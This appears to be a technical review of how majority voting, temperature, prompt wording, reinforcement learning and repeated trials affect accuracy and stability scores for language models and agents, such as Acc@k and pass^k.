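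The study predicted in advance that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions, then tested this on 151 held-out questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. It left Qwen's average accuracy on these questions unchanged at 31.8%.

The share of harmed questions sounds worse than it is, because it ignores the size of the loss. A question whose accuracy falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one that falls from 47% to zero. The share also follows closely from the model's low accuracy. Qwen's vote is wrong on about 63% of the questions, but when Bahuguna collected a second set of 64 responses per question, only about 5% of the questions had no correct response. A single response would therefore occasionally have been right on nearly every question where the vote fails, so the share of harmed questions had to be near 58%. Voting still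 gives slightly more correct answers overall, so the result matters more to someone who assumes that the vote is the safer choice on each question.

Bahuguna tested an "agreement gate" that decides which questions to vote on. It first takes eight responses and returns their answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it votes over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a percentage point below an ordinary 64-response vote, but it used roughly a third fewer responses.

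The gate was unlikely to do better. It only switches between a small vote and a large one, and when six of eight responses agree, a larger sample will nearly always have the same winner. Falling back on a single response would avoid the harm, but the gate never does that. High agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. When at least 75% of all Qwen's responses to a question agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on questions where no answer had half of the responses.

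The probability that Qwen assigned to its chosen letter was no more useful for picking between its responses. Even in responses that disagreed with the vote, the model typically favoured its chosen letter over the next option by at least 780 million to one. Across the benchmark, the odds exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82% of correct responses and 76% of wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between correct and wrong responses to the same question. The reasoning has probably settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

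Both models are small and neither is a reasoning model. Llama's Acc@1 is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen provides the better evidence. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but couldn't test them comparably on a small budget. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, hit the 4,096-token limit on every attempt before reaching an answer. The harm rates are therefore weak evidence of how often voting would hurt a model that gets most of these questions right.

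### Outvoted answers and missing answers

A vote fails either because the correct answer loses or because no response contains it. A better way to choose among the responses can fix only the first problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often each happens with three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. Votes over 16 responses were right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% interval: 32% to 56%).

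A similar split appears outside mathematics. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to plan responses to disasters by choosing from 26 software tools and specifying how each tool's output feeds into the next. A plan counted as correct only if it matched an expert-checked reference, and only identical plans counted as votes for the same answer. The table compares results from four studies.

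| Study | Responses | Vote right | Correct answer present but not chosen | Correct answer absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues, all problems counted equally | 32 | 94.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Ma and Zhang, three models | 16 | 78.4% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| Yue and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64 | 66.3% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 66.1% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
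| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 70.5% | 16.4% | 13.1% |

The last two columns depend on the number of responses. With one response per task, Qwen3.5-9B produced a correct plan for 107 of the 183 disaster tasks, and with 34 it did so for 159. From the fourth response onwards, the vote was right on 124 to 129 tasks, because the extra correct plans were mostly for tasks where a wrong plan was more common. A high share of outvoted answers can therefore result from a large sample as well as from a poor selection method.

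Ma and Zhang tested three ways of overriding a vote. Each used eight more answers and replaced the vote's answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The table shows the results per 100 cases when the minimum was five and when it was six.

| Source of the eight answers | Agreement needed | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs written by the same model and then run | 5 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
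| Programs written by the same model and then run | 6 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Reasoning by a more accurate model | 5 | 9.04 | fewer than it corrected |

The remaining method, further reasoning by the same model, rarely changed a vote. It usually confirmed correct votes, and when the vote was wrong, the new responses seldom agreed enough on another answer to replace it. It changed no votes when at least seven of the eight responses had to agree.

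Help from a more accurate model is less impressive when compared with using that model alone. When the weakest of the three models got help from either of the others, the combination was less accurate than a vote over the helper's eight responses. The weakest model's 16 responses took extra computation and lowered accuracy.

Programs gave a smaller benefit and fewer errors, perhaps because running code avoids some calculation mistakes. But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, and the study didn't isolate the effect of running the code. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the vote on only eight distinct problems.

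Asking a language model to choose among the leading answers can be less accurate than taking the most common one. In the disaster-planning study, a model with access to the tools' specifications reviewed the three most common plans. It corrected 90 wrong votes but overturned 175 right ones. Letting it intervene only when the vote was close avoided most of these losses but gave no reliable gain.

### Wrong answers that keep winning

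Some of the plans that outvoted the correct one might have been equally good but different from the reference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 60 lost votes. In 57, the winning plan contained a real mistake: 35 used the wrong tool and 22 connected steps wrongly. The other three differed from the reference only in the order of independent steps. This was not an independent check, because the three human reviewers saw labels that a language model had already given the cases.

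Many of these mistakes recurred. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B twice with the same prompt. The correct plan lost the vote in both runs on 25 tasks, and on 24 of them the same wrong plan won both times. A third run would probably have picked most of those wrong plans again. This recurrence rate doesn't cover tasks that failed in only one run.

Changing the prompt sometimes stopped the same wrong answer from winning. With GPT-4o-mini, voting chose a wrong answer on 22 tasks under a prompt taken from a search procedure, and the same wrong answer won under the basic prompt on only five of them. On one task, a plan that wrongly connected two independent steps received 25 of 32 votes under the basic prompt and one under the other. Qwen3.5-9B's errors changed less. Voting failed under both prompts on 15 tasks, and the same wrong answer won both times on 14 of them.

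The same plan can keep winning the vote even when the samples are independent. Under the basic prompt, the winning wrong plans received an average of 68% of GPT-4o-mini's votes. If each sample has a 68% chance of producing a particular plan, that plan will win the vote in almost every run.

### How many votes are eight votes worth?

Researchers often attribute the limits of voting to correlated errors. The argument starts from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Suppose a jury chooses between two options, and each juror independently has the same probability p of being right. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5.

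When the jurors' errors are correlated, extra votes carry less information. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between any two. The average of N scores has variance

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

Independent votes would give the same variance if their number were

Effective number of votes = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

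Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used this formula to motivate an experiment in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, which allowed five hours on one graphics processor for 50 problems. If identical prompts lead to shared mistakes, giving the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, should make their errors less correlated and the vote more accurate.

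Varying the prompt across attempts brought no benefit and no clear harm in Nitarach's experiment. With the original prompt for all eight attempts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Replacing three, five or six of the eight prompts led to scores of 40, 40 and 38. All three are within one standard deviation of the baseline and each mixture ran only once, which is too little evidence for Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity made performance worse. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first run and then 38 and 34.

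The correlation in the formula can be positive across the benchmark even if the responses to each question are independent. If the first response to a randomly chosen question is correct, the question is more likely to be easy, so the second response is also more likely to be correct. This correlation is the ρ that Liu estimates from two responses per question, and it reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty.

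Putting this ρ into the formula can give a misleading answer. Consider two models on questions with two possible answers:

- The first, one of Liu's five distributions, has q = 0.4 on 30% of the questions and q = 0.9 on the rest.
- The second has q = 0.54 on about 54% of the questions and q = 1 on the rest.

Both models have an Acc@1 of 75% and a ρ of 0.28, so the formula gives each at most 3.6 effective votes. But with enough votes, the first model's accuracy falls to 70% and the second's rises to 100%. In both cases, the responses to any one question are independent. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to each question separately, with p equal to that question's q, and some questions can have a q below 0.5 even when the average is above 0.5.

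Dependence between responses to the same question is a different problem. It could arise from a cache, as in Liu's test, or if one attempt could read another. The extra responses would then contain less information. Different prompts don't remove this dependence, but they do change q and the probabilities of the wrong answers, which may help or hurt.

Nitarach does try to measure correlation separately on each problem and reports 19 estimates, all negative, as evidence that high-temperature sampling had left no correlation for different prompts to remove. With v correct responses out of N, the estimate is

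[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every possible v except 0 and N, where it is undefined. It is −0.5 for three responses and −0.143 for eight, whatever the model does, so the 19 negative values contain no information about dependence. A useful test would check whether the number of correct responses to the same question varies more across many separate batches than independent sampling would predict.

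Extra attempts can also reduce accuracy directly. In the competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31.0 problems over three runs with eight attempts per problem, but only 26 in a run with 32 attempts. All the attempts shared the same five hours, so each had less time when there were 32. The voting formulas assume that adding attempts leaves q unchanged, which isn't true when the attempts share a fixed budget.

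The organisers estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap between this estimate and the vote scores to correct answers that lost the vote. Some of the gap must instead come from the vote having only eight attempts, because a correct answer that appears once in 20 attempts will often be absent from eight.

### Agreement on errors in frontier models

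More accurate models can also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues reworded each question without changing its meaning. For 60% of the errors, the model's consistency score across the rewordings was at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

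Together, these figures mean that about 47% of errors stayed the same across every rewording, so neither a vote across the versions nor a perfect choice among them could have corrected them. Since about 10% of answers were wrong to begin with, extra attempts could have added only around 5 points. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, which limits how much either could correct the other.

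These results come from reworded prompts, so they don't measure the gain from voting over repeated samples of one prompt. The legal-document study measured that gain for recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude-Sonnet-5, and found none distinguishable from zero.

### When the correct answer wins

Park and colleagues also sorted their 3,600 model-problem pairs by the share of the 32 responses that were correct. This shows which problems a majority vote can get right despite some wrong responses.

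| Share of responses correct | Pairs | Vote right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 91 | 0% |
| Above 0%, up to 25% | 121 | 23.1% |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 91 | 79.1% |
| Above 50% | 3,297 | 100% |

The last row is true by arithmetic. In the third row, the vote usually succeeded even though at least half of the responses were wrong. Most of these problems have open-ended numerical answers, and wrong responses tend to give different answers, whereas Althoubi found that wrong responses on GPQA Diamond often give the same one.

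Voting helps most when a model often gets a question right but not every time, and when its errors are spread across different answers. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had little to gain on *SafeLawBench* because its answers to a given question were almost always right or almost always wrong. The small models on GPQA Diamond gave varied answers, but the correct one often got fewer votes than a wrong one.

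## How do temperature, prompt wording and training change the gain?

The gain depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as on the model, because all three affect the success probability q. The same model can therefore show a large gain in one evaluation and none in another.

### Lower temperature concentrates the answers

Suppose a model answers with a single token, and its three candidate answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, so the leading answer becomes more likely whether it is right or wrong.

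The table applies this to two questions. The correct answer starts with 50% on question A and 30% on question B, where a wrong answer starts higher.

| Temperature | q on A | q on B | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Any-attempt gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 50.0 points |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% | 86.8% | 42.1 points |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 49.5% | 65.5% | 16.0 points |
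| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

An evaluator who tested this model only near temperature 0 would find perfect correctness stability, though the model is very unstable at temperature 1. The voting gain also disappears as the temperature approaches 0, because Acc@1 rises to 50%. A vote over very many responses scores 50% at every temperature above zero, since temperature doesn't change how the answers rank by probability.

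In longer responses, temperature acts on every token rather than on the final answer, so the most common final answer can also change. Higher temperatures usually help Acc@k up to a point. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval at temperatures from 0 to 1.4 and found that Acc@k generally rose with temperature. But a base model can become incoherent above 1.0, which lowers q on nearly every problem.

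Other decoding rules can have the same effect as a low temperature. Diffusion language models, for example, can fill in the tokens of a response in any order. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that filling in the highest-confidence tokens first raises Acc@1 but makes Acc@k level off sooner than it does with a random order.

### Consistency in small and medium models

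In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched, right or wrong. Small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of questions.

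On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the average for small models fell from 69% at temperature 0.3 to 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. These averages exclude one very inconsistent model. Two Granite models of different sizes have identical published results in every column, probably because of a copying error. Removing one of them would change the averages by only a point or two.

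The paper's results also show what happened to voting.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent questions | Average accuracy | Vote of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59.0% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 25% | 52.0% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 42.8% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 48.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 46.5% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% | 81% |
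| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 80% |

As the temperature rises, the voting gain for Llama-3-8B grows from about 2 points to about 14, because single-response accuracy falls sharply while majority-vote accuracy falls slightly. The vote figures are sums of rounded percentages and count a tie as correct if the right answer is among those tied for first, so they are slightly generous.

Temperature has little effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the other two medium-sized models were also far more consistent than the small ones. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Mixtral 8x7B answered 99% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but 29% of all its answers were consistently wrong. Consistency seems to depend on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, as well as on size. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on 50% of questions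 at temperature 1.0, compared with 11% for the base version.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even greedy decoding often gives different outputs in practice. Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024). Accuracy differed by up to 15 points between runs. The table shows some of their results for prompts that included a few solved examples.

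| Model and task | Right at least once in ten runs | Median run | Right in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college maths | 39% | 38% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B, college maths | 50% | 22.5% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college maths | 75% | 31.5% | 3% |

The outer columns are Acc@10 and the all-correct rate. With sampling supposedly switched off, GPT-4o gained roughly 19 points on college maths when any correct attempt counted, and almost nothing on logical deduction. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much steadier than GPT-4o on the maths but much less accurate.

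Atil and colleagues used models hosted by other companies, so they could only guess at the cause. They suspected techniques that speed up servers, such as processing several users' requests together. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without those techniques, its output was the same every time. The 27.5-point any-attempt gain in the table therefore came at least partly from how the hosted model was run.

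Later work has identified rounding as the numerical mechanism. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model's token scores are sums of many products, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds them. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher. The model then generates every later token from a different text, which may explain why longer outputs were less stable in the 2024 experiments.

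Wang and colleagues describe two remedies from 2025 for differences between runs at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues traced losses of accuracy to rounding and recommended higher numerical precision. Horace He, working with Thinking Machines Lab, wrote processing routines whose results do not depend on the batch. Without such measures, repeated runs at temperature 0 are a poor substitute for independent samples, because the server's workload can determine how they differ.

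### Repeating one prompt and varying its wording

A model can give the same answer every time to one prompt and a different answer when the wording changes. Suppose a deterministic model answers each question correctly under half of the possible wordings. With one fixed wording, it scores 50% however many attempts it gets, and both gains are zero. If every attempt uses a randomly chosen wording, Acc@1 is still 50%, but Acc@5 is 97%.

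In the legal-document study, for example, Gemini-3.5-Flash always gave the same answer when the request was identical, but some of its answers changed between versions of the request.

Let q_w be the success probability under wording w. If each attempt draws its wording at random, then

P(all k attempts fail) = (1 − average q_w)^k

If all k attempts repeat one randomly chosen wording, the chance that they all fail is the average of (1 − q_w)^k, where q_w is the success rate with wording w. This chance is never lower than when each attempt draws its own wording at random, because (1 − q_w)^k is a convex function of q_w. With two equally likely wordings that succeed 90% and 10% of the time, Acc@5 is 96.9% if each attempt draws its own wording and 70.5% if all five use the same one. If the better wording were known in advance, repeating it would raise Acc@5 further.

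Wang and colleagues tested the effect of varying the prompt, using 100 responses per problem from GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.6. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, Acc@100 was 82.1% with a fixed prompt and 89.9% when each prompt included one of several problem-solving instructions. Adding nonsense verse gave 81.6%, so the variation has to be relevant. Adding ideas about baking did not help on maths or programming problems either, nor did repeating the question word for word.

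In another test, a model first wrote ideas for solving each problem, and the researchers added a different idea to each prompt.

| Benchmark | Fixed prompt, Acc@100 | The model's own ideas | Ideas from four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

The last column is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than the gains from GPT-4o-mini's own ideas, because ideas from other models can contain knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks.

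The same variation brought no consistent improvement on MATH when a majority vote chose the answer, since a correct answer must also be the most common one to win. Consider two questions with two possible answers each:

| | q on first question | q on second question | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 0.6 | 0 | 30% | 49.5% | 34.1% |
| Alternative wording | 0.2 | 0.4 | 30% | 79.7% | 18.8% |
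| Random mix of both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 79.7% | 18.8% |

Compared with the original wording, the mix leaves Acc@1 unchanged and raises Acc@5 by 30 points. But majority voting gets worse, because the correct answer is no longer the most common one on the first question and still isn't on the second.

### Agreement across languages

Translation is a larger change of wording. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave tool-using agents the same tasks in 41 languages. They compared the agents' sequences of actions, such as translating, searching and calculating, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical sequences.

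For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0 raised the similarity between two runs in the same language from 0.80 to 0.91, but similarity between runs in different languages stayed at 0.66. Repeating only the English prompt would therefore make the agent look much more stable at the lower temperature, even though changing the language affected its actions as much as before.

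Voting by taking the most common action sequence from five runs had a similar effect in a test on 300 tasks at temperature 0.7.

| Model | Change in same-language similarity | Change in cross-language similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.078 | +0.052 |
| Sarvam-M | +0.071 | +0.053 |

Voting made the agents more alike across languages, but it increased their agreement with themselves more. These scores measure the similarity of action sequences rather than the accuracy of answers, and even sequences for unrelated tasks have an average similarity of about 0.56. The agents only named their tools and did not run them.

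### Reinforcement learning and the any-attempt gain

Training changes the model itself, and one common method acts directly on the gap between Acc@1 and Acc@k. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a model writes several responses to a problem, software checks the answers, and training makes the correct responses more likely. A widely used version called GRPO gives each response a weight, known as its advantage:

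Advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

With a reward of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, if two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. This happens 92% of the time for a problem with q = 0.01. The method therefore works best on problems the model already solves fairly often, so it raises Acc@1 but has little direct effect on Acc@k at large k.

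In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), reinforcement learning improved majority voting on two benchmarks but not Acc@k. The paper concluded that training had made correct answers already among the model's responses more common, rather than adding fundamental abilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) similarly found that, with 256 responses per problem, reinforcement learning raised Acc@1 and vote accuracy, while Acc@256 stayed level or fell slightly.

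In the main study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a hard competition set. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | MATH-500 Acc@1 | MATH-500 Acc@256 | Omni-MATH Acc@1 | Omni-MATH Acc@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
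| 150 | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 75.4% | 96.0% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 training steps, Acc@1 on MATH-500 had more than doubled and Acc@256 had risen by one point. On Omni-MATH, the any-attempt gain (Acc@256 minus Acc@1) fell from 58.9 to 35.6 points over the whole run. Acc@1 rose by 18.1 points, and Acc@256 fell by 5.2 points as the model lost the ability to solve some problems it could previously solve in 256 attempts. That loss can't be detected from the gain alone, because a rise in Acc@1 also shrinks the gain.

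Some of the improvement in Acc@1 may come from better formatting. The researchers gave the base model no worked examples, and they note that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses without them.

The study also found that in other model families, in programming and in visual maths, the trained model led at small k but the base model caught up or overtook it at large k. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, instead raised the curve at every k.

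Reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, as lowering the temperature does, but this doesn't fully explain why the trained model's Acc@k is lower than the base model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its Acc@k improved slightly but remained lower.

They concluded that the base model's abilities set the limit for current RLVR. As partial evidence, they reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two problems. The Acc@k results are much stronger evidence.

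### Evidence that training can add more

Critics have argued that Acc@k gives the base model credit for lucky answers. This is a fair concern in maths, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and reports gains from RLVR at every k. However, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing also can't easily explain their programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

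Other studies found gains at large k using the same metric. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), reinforcement learning on models already trained on a stronger model's solutions improved Acc@k on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by about 10 points at every k tested from 8 to 64. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the improvement on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, but the improvement on one version of LiveCodeBench was still 5 points at k = 128. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, which trains for longer, also expanded the set of solvable problems on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks but reached a plateau on others.

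The order of training can also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on GSM8K, starting from one partly trained model. Applying it directly to that model raised both Acc@1 and Acc@32, but applying it after training the model on worked solutions raised Acc@1 and lowered Acc@32.

Acc@256 can also stay flat or fall while a model improves on some individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that after standard training, the model could solve some problems it previously couldn't, but could no longer solve some others. Limiting updates to problems with no correct response in eight attempts raised Acc@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found that models most easily lost the ability to solve problems they had rarely answered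 correctly, and proposed preserving the base model's behaviour on those problems.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary RLVR with a version that adds a teacher. In each of the teacher version's three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three benchmarks, the teacher version raised Acc@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

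Some models changed far more than that small average loss. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average Acc@256 by about 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by about 15. With the teacher, 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but 38 others became unsolved, and a second run of the unchanged base models would probably have solved some of the 538 by luck. The counts are also uncertain, because the percentages reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 listed. The overall improvement still looks real, but it came from the teacher's solutions and reinforcement learning together.

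Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can improve simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions that were previously absent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Acc@256 can't settle this disagreement. If training raises q on a problem from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. The problem will usually look newly solvable, even though the base model could already solve it about once in a thousand attempts. That is a real improvement for most practical purposes. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary RLVR mainly improves Acc@1, and that gains at large k are possible but depend on the starting model, the training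 problems and the length of training.

### Making two gains comparable

Two gains are comparable only at the same k and on the same questions, with the same scoring rules. Besides the prompt, sampling, stopping and numerical settings that Hariri and colleagues list, evaluators need to report:

- the exact model version, including any further training
- whether the attempts repeated one prompt or used different wordings
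- the serving software, and whether a cache could return an old response

At the same temperature, one model's responses can be more varied than another's. Yue and colleagues measured output entropy, or how spread out a model's token choices are, on AMC 2023. At temperature 0.6, the model they tested after reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22. To match the base model's entropy at temperature 0.6, they had to raise the trained model's temperature to 0.9, which brought its entropy to 0.47. Comparing models at several temperatures is therefore more informative than comparing them at a single shared setting.

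## Which scores measure stability directly?

A model can have a tiny any-attempt gain and still fail often in repeated use. Suppose its success probability q is 0.99 on every question. Even 100 attempts per question can add only 1 point to its score. But the chance of 100 correct responses in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent uses. A 95% chance of no failures in 100 uses would require q to be about 0.9995.

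### The all-correct rate

The all-correct rate, pass^k, counts a question only if all k responses are correct:

pass^k = average of q^k over the questions

Its estimate from a stored pool, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is the share of k-response subsets that contain only correct responses. It is unbiased for the same reason the Acc@k estimate is.

With one response, Acc@k and pass^k both equal Acc@1. As k grows, the two scores diverge for model B from the earlier comparison, which has a q of 0.7 on every question. At k = 2, its Acc@k is 91% and its pass^k is 49%, and by k = 5 its pass^k has fallen to 16.8%. For model A, which always gets the same 70% of the questions right, both scores stay at 70%.

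At k = 2, the two scores are equally far from Acc@1. At larger k, they need not be. For one question,

Any-attempt gain = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)^(k−1))

Loss from requiring all k to be correct = q(1 − q^(k−1))

The loss is at most k − 1 times the gain, and it approaches that limit as q approaches 1. If five attempts gain 2 points, pass^5 is therefore at most 8 points below Acc@1. This limit is loose, and there is no need to rely on it because pass^5 can be calculated from the same responses as Acc@5.

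The following table shows the number of correct responses out of ten for two invented models on five questions.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Acc@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Variable | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 60% |

There are C(10, 4) = 210 ways to choose four responses. On question 1, C(8, 4) = 70 of the variable model's subsets have no wrong response, so its estimated pass^4 is 70/210, or 33.3%. Averaged over the five questions, the variable model has a pass^4 of 12% and an Acc@4 of 98%, compared with 52% and 68% for the steady model. The variable model is better if someone can pick out a correct response, but not if every response has to be right.

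Substituting c/n for q gives 0.8^4, or 41.0%, for question 1 instead of 33.3%. The same shortcut makes Acc@k too low, so a model looks more stable on both scores.

### Agents that succeed once but not every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which get only one chance to serve each customer. In the benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools to change orders or flight bookings. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%.

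If q had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. Most of GPT-4o's repeated success must therefore have come from tasks it completed nearly every time. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so some of the variation came from the customer.

Newer agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in stability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and IT support requests. They ran 18 models 20 times on each task. The table shows five of the models.

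| Model | Acc@1 | Acc@20 | Tasks never completed | Tasks completed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 54 | 38 (7.5%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point in Acc@1, but Astra had mixed results, passing some attempts and failing others, on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi. Kimi completed almost every task at least once, but the number of tasks completed on every attempt was more than three times as high for Astra.

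The percentages in the last column are unbiased estimates of pass^20. The paper's stated method is the (c/n)^k shortcut, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes. For GPT-5.4, the shortcut gives 30.6%, compared with an unbiased estimate of 25.2%.

Some of the variation came from outside the agent, because the simulated user's replies also changed between attempts and system errors counted as failures. Two language models checked a sample of the simulated user's follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they examined.

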